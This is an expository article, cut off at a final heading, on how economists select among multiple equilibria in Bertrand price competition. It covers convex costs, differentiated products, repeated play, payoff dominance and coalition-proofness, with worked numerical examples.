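# Pareto-Optimal Equilibrium Selection in Bertrand Price Competition, and Whether Firms Reach It

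## Price competition and the problem of several equilibria

Bertrand competition, named after the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, is a model economists use to predict prices in markets with few sellers. Firms set their prices at the same time, and buyers then decide how much to buy and from whom. The simplest version predicts a single price, equal to cost. When costs rise steeply with output, or the same firms compete month after month, the model often allows a range of prices, any of which could last once the firms had settled on it. To narrow the prediction, economists need a reason to expect one price in that range rather than another. Many pick the price at which every firm earns the most, which would usually leave buyers worse off.

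### How undercutting drives price to cost

Bertrand made his argument in a review of Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 book, published under the heading *Comptes rendus et analyses* (1883). Cournot had imagined two proprietors who sell identical water from two springs. Bertrand observed that they would do best to join forces, or at least to fix the common price that brought in the most revenue. But whatever common price they chose, either of them could lower his own, attract practically all the buyers and double his revenue, provided the other let him.

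The modern version gives both firms the same constant cost for every unit. *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners* (2026) states the rules this way: the firm with the lowest price serves all the demand at that price, and firms that tie split the demand equally. Suppose buyers want 10 − p units at price p, and each unit costs 2 to make. If both firms charge 6, they sell 4 units between them at a margin of 4, for a total profit of 16, or 8 each. A firm that cuts its price to 5.90 sells 4.1 units and earns 15.99. Its rival now earns nothing and has the same reason to go a little lower. At every common price above 2, each firm can gain by undercutting the other. At 2, neither can gain by changing its price, because a cut means selling at a loss and an increase means selling nothing, so both firms earn zero.

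Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because it implies that two firms are enough to eliminate all profit, which rarely happens in real industries with two or three firms.

As Magnan de Bornier showed in *The “Cournot-Bertrand Debate”* (1992), Bertrand wrote that a price war had no solution, because nothing limited the fall in price, and he seems to have thought that only the common, collusive price could count as one. He never said that price would settle at cost. Irving Fisher first suggested in 1898 that two firms would end at the competitive outcome if each took the other's price as fixed, but he did not believe that businessmen think this way, any more than chess players expect their opponents to leave them alone. The doubt about whether firms undercut each other or reach a price that suits them both therefore goes back to the model's origins.

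### Nash equilibrium, and having too many of them

Economists now state the result using the Nash equilibrium, which John Nash defined in 1950. It is a set of choices in which no firm can gain by changing only its own choice. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, call it the centrepiece of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

In the example above, both firms charging 2 is the only Nash equilibrium. If both charge the same price above 2, either can gain by undercutting the other. If their prices differ and the lower one is above 2, the firm with the higher price can gain by undercutting. If the lower price is exactly 2, the firm charging it can raise its price slightly, keep all the buyers and make a profit. Andersson, Argenton and Weibull (2010), in *Robustness to strategic uncertainty in price competition*, point out that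 the equilibrium is odd because a firm that charges slightly more than cost can never do worse than one that charges cost, and may do better. Each firm stays at 2 only because it can't gain by changing its price while the other charges 2.

The single equilibrium also depends on the assumptions about cost. Dastidar notes in *On some aspects of price competition in a homogeneous product market* that if a firm must pay a fixed cost as soon as it produces anything, the game has no equilibrium, even if firms may choose their prices at random. Other changes create several equilibria, and four of these changes matter most for what follows.

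- Convex costs are costs that rise faster than output, so that each further unit costs more than the last. A firm that undercuts must then serve the whole market at a high cost per unit, and Dastidar (1995), in *On the Existence of Pure Strategy Bertrand Equilibrium*, proved that identical firms with such costs always face more than one equilibrium price.
- With differentiated products, which buyers do not regard as identical, a firm's most profitable price usually rises with its rival's price, and under some patterns of demand low prices all round and high prices all round can both be equilibria.
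- Repeated play lets firms answer a price cut today with low prices tomorrow, which can hold prices at almost any level between cost and monopoly if the firms care enough about the future.
- Price-matching promises, by which a firm undertakes to meet any lower price, remove much of the reward for undercutting, since the rival's customers have no reason to move.

Nash's definition of equilibrium rules out every outcome from which some firm would want to depart, but it gives no basis for predicting which of the remaining outcomes will occur. If equilibrium prices range from one at which firms make no profit to one more than twice as high, the definition is little help in predicting what buyers will pay. Mailath (1998), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, contrasts this with the older theory of competitive markets, where the different equilibria almost always share the properties that economists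 care about, such as efficiency. The equilibria of a game often differ dramatically, so game theory needs a way to select among them.

Mailath describes a team in which each worker chooses high or low effort, and the lowest effort determines everyone's output. If everyone chooses high effort, each receives 5 after deducting the strain of the work. If everyone chooses low effort, each receives 3. A worker who chooses high effort when someone else does not receives 0. Both outcomes in which everyone chooses the same effort are Nash equilibria, because each worker does best by matching the others. All of them prefer the high-effort equilibrium, but a worker who expects low effort from the others does best to choose low effort too. The definition of equilibrium does not cover how workers form these expectations. Firms in a market with several equilibrium prices face the same problem. Each would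 charge the high price if it could count on its rivals to do so, but it has to choose before it sees their prices.

### What "best for the firms" means

From the firms' point of view, one equilibrium Pareto-dominates another if no firm earns less in it and at least one earns more. The Pareto-best equilibrium, if one exists, gives every firm at least as much profit as any other equilibrium does. Payoff dominance is the rule that players will choose this equilibrium.

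Sometimes no such equilibrium exists. In another of Mailath's examples, an employer and a job candidate each name a high or a low wage, and the hiring goes ahead only if they name the same one. If both name the high wage, the candidate gets 3 and the employer gets 2. If both name the low wage, the candidate gets 2 and the employer gets 3. Both outcomes are equilibria, and neither is better for both sides. Identical firms that charge a common price don't have this conflict, because they earn the same profit and so rank the prices in the same order.

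Firms with different costs and roles can also agree on how to rank the equilibria. Pabari, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *A shared-revenue Bertrand game*, analysed a retailer that lets an independent seller offer the same product in its store in return for a share of the revenue. Because the retailer collects a fee even when the seller makes the sale, it has less reason to undercut. With demand of 1 − p, unit costs of 0.2 for the seller and 0.4 for the retailer, and a fee of 20 percent, their formulas give an equilibrium at every price from 0.25 to 0.5, in which both firms charge that price and the seller serves the buyers. At 0.25 the seller breaks even and the retailer collects 0.0375. At 0.5 the seller earns 0.1 and the retailer 0.05, so both prefer the top of the range.

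### Three benchmark prices

The prices that economists use as benchmarks differ from one another in an example with convex costs. Demand is again 10 − p, but now each of two identical firms pays q²/2 to produce q units. Andersson and colleagues use this case, as does Dastidar. Every common price from 2 to 30/7, or about 4.29, is an equilibrium. The table adds the profits and the buyers' gain, which is what the units are worth to buyers minus what they pay for them.

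| Common price | Profit of each firm | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 (lowest equilibrium) | 0.00 | 32.00 | 32.00 |
| 3.33 (competitive price) | 5.56 | 22.22 | 33.33 |
| 4.29 (Pareto-best equilibrium) | 8.16 | 16.33 | 32.65 |
| 6.00 (joint-profit maximum) | 10.00 | 8.00 | 28.00 |

The competitive (or Walrasian) price is the one at which supply equals demand when every firm takes the price as given. Here the cost of a firm's last unit equals the number of units it makes, so at price p each firm would offer p units. The two firms' combined supply, 2p, equals demand, 10 − p, when p is about 3.33. This price is a natural benchmark for experiments, and Abbink and Brandts (2008), in *24. Pricing in Bertrand competition with increasing marginal costs*, compared their laboratory firms' prices with it.

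The Pareto-best equilibrium price in this market is 4.29, the top of the equilibrium range, because both firms' profits rise with price throughout that range. "Pareto-optimal" here refers only to the firms' profits. Compared with the competitive price, buyers lose about 5.9 and the two firms together gain about 5.2. The remaining 0.7 is lost because the firms do not make some units that buyers value above the cost of making them. The total gain to buyers and firms is highest at the competitive price.

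The firms' total profit is highest at a common price of 6, the joint-profit maximum. Each would earn 10 there, more than in any equilibrium in the range. But a firm that charged slightly less than 6 would take the whole market and earn nearly 16, even after paying the higher cost of serving everybody, so a price of 6 cannot hold in a one-shot game, which the firms play only once. The joint-profit maximum is therefore different from the firms' best equilibrium, although economists sometimes speak of "maximising profits together" as if the two were the same. In this market the two prices are 1.71 apart. The gap is as wide as it can be when unit costs are constant, because the only equilibrium price is then equal to unit cost, which makes it the Pareto-best equilibrium by default, while the joint-profit maximum is the monopoly price.

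The gap can also vanish. Dastidar gives an example with the same demand and much steeper costs of 3q², where the equilibrium prices run from 6 to about 8.18 and the joint-profit maximum is 8. Each firm earns 5 at that price. Undercutting would bring in all the buyers but leave a profit of only about 4, because the extra units cost so much to produce. *Bertrand competition in markets with fixed costs* makes the general point that sufficiently convex costs can bring even the joint-profit maximum into the equilibrium range. The joint-profit maximum is then the Pareto-best equilibrium, and the top of the range is slightly worse for both firms. Judging whether an observed price is the firms' best equilibrium therefore requires knowing their costs as well as the price.

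### Measuring how far firms have got

Prices from different markets are hard to compare directly, so researchers often convert profits into a common scale. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, who studied pricing software in simulated markets, used what is here called the profit-gain index:

profit-gain index = (actual profit − one-shot equilibrium profit) ÷ (joint-maximum profit − one-shot equilibrium profit)

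If each firm would earn 20 in the one-shot equilibrium and 30 at the joint-profit maximum, and actually earns 27, the index is (27 − 20) ÷ (30 − 20), or 0.7. A value of 0 means the firms do no better than in the one-shot equilibrium, and 1 means full collusion.

A value of zero on this scale does not necessarily mean that price equals cost. In the main market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, with two differentiated products, the one-shot equilibrium price is about 47 percent above cost, and full collusion roughly doubles that margin. A high value also does not prove that the firms are colluding. Calvano and colleagues call high prices collusive only when they rest on a scheme of rewards and punishments, since firms that fail to find their most profitable price can also end up charging too much. The index cannot distinguish explicit collusion, which relies on communication or agreement,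 from tacit collusion, which involves neither.

The choice of 1 as the upper end also needs justification, because firms may be unable to stay there. Calvano and colleagues consider it a sensible reference point when the discount factor is high enough for full collusion to be an equilibrium of the repeated game. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a firm values next period's profit relative to this period's. In Dastidar's version with two firms and constant unit costs, the discount factor must be at least one half, because a firm that keeps to the monopoly price earns half the monopoly profit every period, while a firm that undercuts earns almost all of it once and nothing afterwards.

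When a market has several one-shot equilibria, the index also depends on which one is used as its zero. In the convex-cost example, suppose the firms settle on their Pareto-best equilibrium and earn 8.16 each. The index is 0.59 if measured from the competitive price, where each firm would earn 5.56. It is 0.82 if measured from the lowest equilibrium, where they would earn nothing, and 0 if measured from the Pareto-best equilibrium itself. For the index to reach 1, each firm would have to earn 10, more than any common price in the equilibrium range would give them. They could sustain that profit only through something outside the one-shot game, such as an agreement or the threat of low prices later.

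## Where the range of equilibrium prices comes from

A range of equilibrium prices appears when undercutting becomes less profitable. Convex costs, differentiated products and repeated play can each cause this, in different ways and under different assumptions about the market.

### Convex costs and the duty to serve every buyer

Dastidar assumed that n identical firms sell the same product. The firms with the lowest price share the buyers equally, and each must serve everyone who comes. If buyers want D(p) units at price p, and q units cost C(q) to make, each of k firms that share the market earns

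vₖ(p) = pD(p)/k − C(D(p)/k).

A firm deciding whether to leave a common price p needs to know only vₙ(p), its profit when all n firms share the market, and v₁(p), its profit if it served the market alone.

A firm that raises its price sells nothing and earns zero, so it has no reason to raise its price as long as vₙ(p) is at least zero. A firm that cuts its price slightly wins every buyer and earns almost exactly v₁(p), so it has no reason to cut its price as long as vₙ(p) is at least v₁(p). The equilibrium prices therefore run from the price where vₙ(p) = 0 up to the price where vₙ(p) = v₁(p). A larger cut would earn even less, because a lone seller's profit falls as its price drops further below the monopoly price, and Andersson and colleagues show that the top of the range never exceeds the monopoly price.

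In the earlier two-firm market, demand is 10 − p and q units cost q²/2. At a common price of 3, each firm makes 3.5 units at a cost of 6.13 and earns a profit of 4.38. A firm that undercuts has to make 7 units, which cost 24.50. The extra 3.5 units cost 5.25 each on average and sell for just under 3, so the firm loses about 3.50.

This comparison also explains why the competitive price always lies inside the range. At the bottom of the range, price equals the average cost of the units in a firm's share of the market. At the top, it equals the average cost of the additional units the firm would have to make if it took the whole market. The competitive price equals the cost of the last unit in the firm's share. With convex costs, that unit costs more than the average of the units before it and less than the average of the additional units. With constant unit costs, all three are the same, and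 the range shrinks to a single price.

Andersson and colleagues prove that all firms charge the same price in every equilibrium of this model. If one firm alone had the lowest price, either it could gain by moving towards the monopoly price, or a rival could share its profit by matching its price.

In the example with n firms, the definition gives a lowest equilibrium price of 10/(2n + 1) and a highest of 10(n + 1)/(3n + 1).

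| Price | Two firms | Three firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest equilibrium | 2.00 | 1.43 | 0.48 |
| Competitive price | 3.33 | 2.50 | 0.91 |
| No-loss price | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Highest equilibrium | 4.29 | 4.00 | 3.55 |
| Joint-profit maximum | 6.00 | 5.71 | 5.24 |

The no-loss price is the lowest price at which a firm serving the whole market alone does not lose money, so v₁(p) = 0 there. It is 10/3 however many firms there are, because it depends only on total demand and one firm's costs. Andersson and colleagues argue that firms unsure of their rivals' prices will settle on it. With two firms it equals the competitive price, so an observer of this market could not tell whether firms chose it because it was the competitive price or because it was the no-loss price. With three firms the competitive price falls to 2.50, while the no-loss price stays at 3.33. At 2.50 each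 firm earns 3.13, but would lose 9.38 if its rivals charged slightly more and left it to serve everyone. At 3.33 each earns 4.94 and would break even if left to serve everyone.

At a price of 4, the top of the range, each of the three firms earns 6. As in the two-firm market, the firms would earn more at their joint-profit maximum (7.14 each at a price of 5.71), but that price is not an equilibrium because a firm that undercut it would earn about 15.31.

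Adding firms lowers the competitive price towards zero in this example, but the highest equilibrium price never falls below 3.33. This is because a firm with a tenth of the market would have to produce ten times as much if it cut its price, at a steeply rising cost. So if firms do reach their best equilibrium, a market with many sellers may remain far from the competitive outcome.

Weibull (2006), in *Price competition and convex costs*, found that equilibrium profits can increase when production becomes more expensive. If the two firms' costs were only q²/4, the highest equilibrium price would be 2.73, and each firm would earn 6.61. Doubling the cost to q²/2 raises that price to 4.29 and each firm's profit to 8.16, because the higher cost makes undercutting less attractive.

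### When the collusive price is itself an equilibrium

If costs rise steeply enough, the range includes the price that maximizes joint profit, as in the earlier example with costs of 3q². Dastidar (2001), in *Collusive outcomes in price competition*, gave a sufficient condition for this. He also concluded that if the cost of an additional unit rises at a constant or slowing rate as output grows, the collusive price is easier to sustain with more firms, a result he called counterintuitive.

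With demand of 10 − p and costs of cq², the condition is c ≥ n/(n − 1). This means c must be at least 2 with two firms, 1.5 with three, and about 1.11 with ten. In the table's market c is 0.5, so the condition fails however many firms there are. *Tacit collusion in a one-shot game of price competition* (Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin, 2012) states that the best equilibrium price for two identical firms is the top of the range or the joint-profit-maximizing price, whichever is lower.

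Firms with different costs have different price ranges, and Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin show that a common price is an equilibrium only if it lies in both firms' ranges. If one firm's costs are q²/2 and the other's are q², their ranges are 2 to 4.29 and 3.33 to 6, which overlap from 3.33 to 4.29. The lower-cost firm sets the upper limit because it has more to gain from undercutting, and the higher-cost firm sets the lower limit because it is the first to make a loss as the price falls. If the second firm's costs were 1.5q², the ranges would share only the price 4.29. This fits Dastidar's finding that the equilibrium can be unique when costs differ.

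Unequal costs can also make the firms disagree about which equilibrium is best. If one firm has costs of 3q² and the other 4q², their price ranges overlap from 6.67 to 8.18. Within that overlap, the first firm earns most at 8 and the second at 8.18. Raising the price from 8 to 8.18 helps the second firm but hurts the first, so there is no Pareto-best equilibrium.

### Where a duty to serve is realistic

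All of these results depend on the firm that undercuts having to serve every buyer it attracts. Dastidar's examples are regulated electricity and telephone companies, and "common carrier" rules that oblige firms to meet all demand at their posted prices. Some shops that run out of a product issue a "rain check", a coupon for buying it later at the advertised price. Andersson and colleagues add businesses with subscriptions or repeat customers, where turning someone away today may lose their business for years. Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin (2019), in *A general model of price competition with soft capacity constraints*, note that many regulators impose this duty to protect consumers. In this model, the duty also protects firms by discouraging them from undercutting each other.

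Without the duty, firms can refuse buyers, and the range may disappear. Suppose both firms charge the competitive price of 3.33. Each sells 3.33 units and would lose money on any additional unit, so if one firm raises its price to 4.44, the other turns away the buyers who would like to switch. If the cheaper firm first serves the buyers willing to pay the most, the firm that raised its price sells 2.22 units and its profit rises from 5.56 to 7.41. The competitive price is therefore not an equilibrium. At any higher common price, a firm can gain by undercutting and selling only as much as it wants.

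Dixon's *Bertrand-Edgeworth Equilibria when Firms Avoid Turning Customers Away* studies firms that can turn buyers away but incur a cost when they do, for example because it offends them. With this cost, the competitive price is an equilibrium in a large enough industry, and so are other prices around it. If the cost is small, all the equilibria are close to the competitive price. A wide range of equilibrium prices therefore requires either a legal duty to serve customers or a heavy penalty for turning them away.

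The range of equilibrium prices also requires that the winning firm make the goods itself. Kamien, Li and Samet (1989), in *Bertrand competition with subcontracting*, kept the convex costs and the duty to supply, but let the winner pay its rival to make some of the goods. When the winner sets the terms of the subcontract, only one equilibrium remains. Winning the whole market is less of a burden if the winner can share the work, so a model without subcontracting seems a poor fit for industries where competitors routinely produce for one another.

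Convex costs are more common than they may sound, because a firm often can't expand its premises or equipment between price changes. In an example from Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin, who build a two-stage model on this idea, a shop with a fixed floor area can sell more only by hiring more people to refill the shelves. Roy Chowdhury's *Bertrand Competition with Non-rigid Capacity Constraints* (2008) also finds an interval of equilibrium prices when firms can exceed their capacity at an additional cost.

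Fixed costs, by contrast, can rule out any equilibrium. Dastidar reports the same result when one firm can always produce the total output more cheaply than two firms dividing it. Utilities, the clearest case of a duty to serve, often have large fixed costs, so the model suits them only if they have already spent that money and can't recover it by closing.

### Differentiated products

Buyers who care which firm they buy from do not all leave when a rival becomes slightly cheaper. In such markets, economists usually assume that prices are strategic complements, meaning that a firm's most profitable price rises or stays the same when its rivals raise theirs.

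Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each sells 10 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If the rival raises its price by 1, the firm sells one more unit and gains its own price on that unit. This gain is larger when the firm charges more, so the firm has a reason to raise its price too. Yildiz uses this check for linear demand in general in the lecture notes *Supermodularity*. In this example, the firm's best price is a quarter of the sum of 10 and the rival's price.

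Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, proved that such games have a highest and a lowest equilibrium. Every firm charges its highest equilibrium price in the first and its lowest in the second. They find these equilibria by having the firms respond repeatedly to each other's prices. If both firms start at 10, their best responses fall to 5, then 3.75, then 3.44, and approach 3.33. If both start at zero, their best responses rise to 2.50, then 3.13, then 3.28, and also approach 3.33. No equilibrium price can lie above the falling sequence or below the rising one, because a firm never lowers its price when its rival raises its own. The equilibrium is unique here because the two sequences approach the same price.

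Many common models also have only one one-shot equilibrium, so there is no question of which one firms choose. Milgrom and Roberts prove this for models with constant unit costs and linear, logit or CES demand. Logit and CES are standard formulas for how buyers divide their purchases among similar products.

More than one equilibrium can exist when buyers fall into distinct groups. For example, two towns might each have one shop with no production costs. Each town has 28 buyers who will pay at most 2 and never travel, and 10 richer buyers who will pay up to 10 and will go to the other town if the price there is more than 5 lower.

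If both shops charge 2, each sells to all 38 local buyers and earns 76. A shop that raised its price could charge its 10 richer customers at most 7 before losing them, so it would earn at most 70. If both shops charge 10, each sells only to its 10 richer customers and earns 100. A shop that cut its price to just under 5 would also win the other town's richer buyers, but it would earn less than 100 from the 20 customers. Cutting the price to 2 would attract 48 customers and bring in 96. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, and both shops prefer the higher price.

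The preference for high prices is general. Compare the highest equilibrium with any other. Let h be one firm's price in the highest equilibrium and H its rivals' prices. Let l and L be the corresponding prices in the other equilibrium. The firm's profit π then satisfies

π(h, H) ≥ π(l, H) ≥ π(l, L).

The first inequality holds because h is the firm's best response when its rivals charge H. The second holds because a firm that keeps its price fixed, at a level that covers its costs, earns at least as much when its rivals charge more. The same argument applies to every firm, so the highest equilibrium is Pareto-best. The firms need not be identical, so this result is more widely useful than the one for identical firms with convex costs.

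The highest equilibrium still generally falls short of the joint-profit maximum. Milgrom and Roberts point out that when profits change smoothly with prices, all the firms would gain if each charged somewhat more than in the highest equilibrium. A small increase barely reduces the profit of the firm that makes it, because its price was already the most profitable response to the others' prices, and it sends customers to the other firms. In the linear example, each firm earns 22.22 at the equilibrium price of 3.33 and would earn 25 if both charged 5. The two shops reach their joint-profit maximum, but only because they would lose all their remaining customers if they charged more than 10.

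The assumption of strategic complements can fail even with linear demand. *Non-Supermodular Price-Setting Games* (Cumbul and Virág, 2014) studies markets where two or more efficient firms keep their prices just low enough to exclude a weaker one. In the paper's example, two firms have unit costs of 15 and a third has unit costs of 23.2. The demand formula implies that the third firm stays out as long as the other two prices total at most 39.6. If one of the efficient firms raises its price, the other has to lower its own to keep the third firm out.

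Any pair of prices that adds up to 39.6 is an equilibrium as long as both lie between about 19.69 and 19.91. Each of the two firms earns more when its own price is at the lower end of this range and the other's is at the upper end. None of these infinitely many equilibria is best for both firms, so payoff dominance can't be used to select one. The range in this example is so narrow that buyers would hardly notice the difference, but the example shows that the result about the highest equilibrium depends on which firms are active as well as on the shape of demand.

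### Repeated play

Firms that compete repeatedly can keep prices high even when their products are identical and their unit costs are constant. Suppose n firms charge a common price p above unit cost, sharing a total profit of Π each period, until one of them undercuts. After that, they all charge unit cost forever. Charging unit cost is the equilibrium of the one-shot game, so no firm can gain by deviating from this punishment.

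Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, compare the two choices open to each firm. A firm that keeps to the price earns Π/n in every period. With a discount factor of δ, this is worth

(Π/n)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = Π/(n(1 − δ)).

A firm that undercuts earns almost all of Π once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the price is at least as good if Π/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ Π, which simplifies to

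δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The profit Π cancels out, so the condition is the same for every price from unit cost to the monopoly price. Firms that are patient enough to sustain a price slightly above unit cost are also patient enough to sustain the monopoly price, which earns them the most.

The two-firm threshold of one half rises to 0.67 with three firms and 0.9 with ten. More competitors make collusion harder in the repeated game, the reverse of Dastidar's result for convex costs. A firm with a smaller market share has less to lose from a price war and more to gain from taking its rivals' customers. With convex costs, it must also increase output more, at greater expense, to serve those customers. Ivaldi and colleagues show that when shares are unequal, a firm with a share s of the market needs δ ≥ 1 − s, so if two firms divide the market 70 to 30, the smaller one must have a discount factor of at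 least 0.7.

These thresholds are less demanding than they look. If δ reflects only an interest rate R per period, the condition becomes R ≤ 1/(n − 1), so R can be as high as 100 percent for two firms and 50 percent for three. A period is the time rivals take to notice and answer a price cut. If that takes a month and the annual interest rate is 10 percent, as many as 126 firms could sustain the monopoly price. Few people would expect that many to manage it, so impatience is probably not the main obstacle in most markets. The calculation assumes that every firm sees every price and that no newcomer enters. Ivaldi and colleagues explain that easy entry weakens the threat of a price war, because firms have less to lose from one if entrants will take their profits anyway.

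The all-or-nothing character of the condition is also special to identical products with constant costs. More generally, according to Escrihuela-Villar (2026), in *On Collusion Sustainability and the Elasticity of Substitution*, the discount factor must be at least

(deviation profit − collusive profit) ÷ (deviation profit − one-shot equilibrium profit).

In the linear example with differentiated products, a firm that departs from a common price of 5 does best to charge 3.75, which earns it 28.13. The threshold is therefore (28.13 − 25) ÷ (28.13 − 22.22), or about 0.53. It falls to 0.38 at a common price of 4.50 and to 0.22 at a price of 4. Firms too impatient to sustain a price of 5 may therefore still sustain one between the one-shot equilibrium price and 5, and the upper end of the range rises gradually with their patience.

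Weibull found that convex costs typically give an interval of equilibrium prices in repeated play too. When the one-shot game has several equilibria, firms can punish price cuts by switching to a less profitable one. For example, if the two firms with costs of q²/2 hold the price at 6, each earns 10. They can sustain that price with a discount factor as low as 0.375 if they respond to a cut by charging 2 for ever, which leaves both with zero profit. If they respond by charging 4.29, their best one-shot equilibrium price, they need a discount factor of about 0.77, because each still earns 8.16 during the punishment.

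Firms may be able to sustain cooperation even when they know which period is the last. With constant unit costs, they charge unit cost in the last period whatever happened before, so undercutting in the period before it can't be punished, and cooperation unravels back to the start. Dastidar notes that this need not happen when the one-shot game has more than one equilibrium. The same two firms could charge 6 in the first of two periods and 4.29 in the second, on the understanding that the second price will be 2 if either undercuts. A firm that cooperates earns 10 in the first period and 8.16 in the second, while one that undercuts earns just under 16 and then nothing. A discount factor of about 0.74 is enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

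A long price war also hurts the firms that wage it, which weakens the threat. After one firm cuts its price, all of them would gain by forgiving it and restoring the high price, and a firm that expects forgiveness has little to fear from cutting. In *Costly Renegotiation in Repeated Bertrand Games*, Andersson and Wengström (2010) allowed firms to renegotiate in this way at a cost. They found that even small renegotiation costs can greatly change which outcomes are equilibria. For any such cost, sufficiently patient firms can still sustain collusive profits.

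Repeated competition allows the widest range of equilibrium prices, from unit cost to the monopoly price. Ivaldi and colleagues acknowledge that economic theory does not predict which of these prices an industry will reach. Escrihuela-Villar selects the equilibrium in which the firms share the highest profit equally, and calls this the standard approach in the literature.

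## The case for the equilibrium that all firms prefer

In the two-firm market with demand of 10 − p and costs of q²/2, any price from 2 to 4.29 can be an equilibrium. Both firms earn more at higher prices in this range, and each knows that the other does too. Economists who rely on payoff dominance therefore predict a price of 4.29.

### Collective rationality

The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made this reasoning a general rule in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. They treated payoff dominance as a matter of collective rationality, arguing that rational players have no reason to settle for an equilibrium when another makes them all better off. They gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance, the rule that players choose the equilibrium that is safer when they are unsure what the others will do.

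The argument is most persuasive when put in terms of expectations. Suppose everyone believed that rational firms charge 3 in this market. Each firm would then charge 3 and earn 4.38, so the belief would prove correct. If everyone believed that rational firms charge 4.29, that belief would also prove correct, and each firm would earn 8.16. Both firms can work this out, and nothing requires them to hold the less profitable belief. Neither has to trust the other to pass up a profit, since a firm gains nothing by undercutting 4.29. Each would need that trust to charge 6, the price that maximizes joint profit.

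The weak point, as in Mailath's team of workers, is that each firm chooses only its own price. Their common interest gives the firms a reason to change their expectations together, but neither can be sure that the other has done so. Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin (2014), in *Tacit Collusion in a One-Shot Game of Price Competition with Soft Capacity*, call payoff dominance the natural rule when it is common knowledge that both players are fully rational, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Real firms rarely know that much about each other. Repetition may partly make up for this. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk, in *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*, found that bidders in repeated laboratory auctions often reached, without communicating, the outcomes that paid them best.

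Cabon-Dhersin and Drouhin set risk dominance aside because, they say, it cannot be applied to a market with convex costs, which has infinitely many equilibria. This is a limit of the method and gives little evidence of how firms act when they are unsure what their rivals will charge. Andersson and colleagues modelled that uncertainty differently and obtained a single price from the same range of equilibrium prices.

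### Agreements that smaller groups would break

If firms could meet before setting their prices, they would presumably agree on the equilibrium they all prefer. Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston asked in 1987 which agreements would survive if groups of players, as well as single players, could break them. They called an equilibrium coalition-proof if no group can make all its members better off by changing their choices together. A joint change counts only if none of the group's members would then abandon it.

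With two firms, the only coalition is the pair itself, so the coalition-proof equilibrium is the one both prefer, at a price of 4.29. With three firms, the Pareto-best equilibrium price is 4, and each firm earns 6. A firm that undercut alone would also earn about 6, so it has no reason to. But if two firms together charge slightly less than 4, each sells 3 units instead of 2 and earns about 7.50. Neither would then undercut the other, because serving the whole market would reduce its profit to about 6. An agreement on 4 is therefore not coalition-proof, since two firms can gain by a joint price cut that neither would break.

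In this market, the most damaging group is the one that leaves out a single firm, because its members have the least extra output to produce. The coalition-proof price is therefore the price at which n − 1 firms gain nothing by excluding the last one:

vₙ₋₁(p) = vₙ(p), which gives p = 10(2n − 1)/(2n² − 1).

| Price | Two firms | Three firms | Ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 3.33 | 2.50 | 0.91 |
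| Coalition-proof price | 4.29 | 2.94 | 0.95 |
| Pareto-best equilibrium | 4.29 | 4.00 | 3.55 |

A single firm that undercuts nine others has to produce ten times as much, and the cost of doing so deters it. If nine firms undercut the tenth together, each has to produce only a ninth more. Those extra units cost scarcely more than the ones before them, so the price can't stay far above the cost of the last unit.

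Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta (2004), in *Coalition-proof Bertrand equilibria*, proved that identical firms which must serve every buyer have exactly one coalition-proof equilibrium. *Bertrand competition in markets with fixed costs* reports that the price in this equilibrium falls as the number of firms rises and approaches the competitive price in the limit. When costs differ, a coalition-proof equilibrium still exists if the firms share the market in proportion to what each would supply competitively, but there may be more than one. Roy Chowdhury (2009), in *Free Entry Bertrand Competition*, found that with free entry the only coalition-proof price is the lowest equilibrium price, at which every active firm just covers its average cost.

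Coalition-proofness therefore supports payoff dominance for two firms and contradicts it for three or more. A defender of payoff dominance could reply that firms unable to meet can't form groups, but it is then also harder to explain how they would all come to expect the highest equilibrium price. If all the firms can communicate well enough to agree on a price of 4, two of them can probably also agree to charge 3.99.

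### Whether a promise carries any information

Robert Aumann raised a different doubt in 1990, which applies even to two players. In his example, each player chooses a risky or a safe action. Each receives 9 if both choose the risky action and 7 if both choose the safe one. If they choose differently, the player who chose the safe action receives 8 and the other receives nothing. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and both players prefer the one in which they choose the risky action.

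Suppose the players talk beforehand and each promises to take the risky action. A player who intends to play safe would make the same promise, because he receives 8 if the other believes him and 7 if not. A cautious listener therefore learns nothing about his intentions from the promise and has no more reason to take the risk than before.

The objection fails in the two-firm market with convex costs. A firm that intends to charge 3 earns 4.38 if its rival also charges 3, but loses 3.50 if it persuades the rival to charge 4.29, because it then has to serve every buyer itself. A firm that intends to charge 4 also prefers a match, earning 7.50 if the rival matches and 6 if the rival charges more. This holds at every price in the equilibrium range, because the condition for being in the range, v₁(p) ≤ v₂(p), is also the condition for preferring a match. A firm therefore gains from saying it will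 charge 4.29 only if it intends to, so its rival can believe it.

With three firms, the objection partly applies again. A single firm planning to charge 3.50 would still rather have both rivals match it than serve the market alone. But if two firms plan to charge 3.50, each earns 6.09 if the third charges more and 5.24 if it matches them, so they have an incentive to assure the third firm that the price will be 4.

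With differentiated products, Aumann's objection holds even for two firms. In the example of two towns with one shop each, both shops charging 2 and both charging 10 are equilibria. A shop that plans to charge 2 earns 76 if the other shop does the same and 96 if the other shop charges 10, because it then wins the richer buyers from the other town. So it would promise to charge 10 whatever price it intended to charge. The same is true wherever a firm sells more when its rivals charge more, as long as its own price covers the cost of the extra units. These are the markets in which a Pareto-best equilibrium is easiest to find. The objection also applies to firms with identical products and constant unit costs that compete repeatedly, because a firm about to undercut its rivals wants them to keep their prices up.

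Where the objection fails, talking could help firms reach the equilibrium they all prefer. This doesn't imply that they would reach it without talking, and competition law in most countries forbids such talks.

### The best price that firms can sustain

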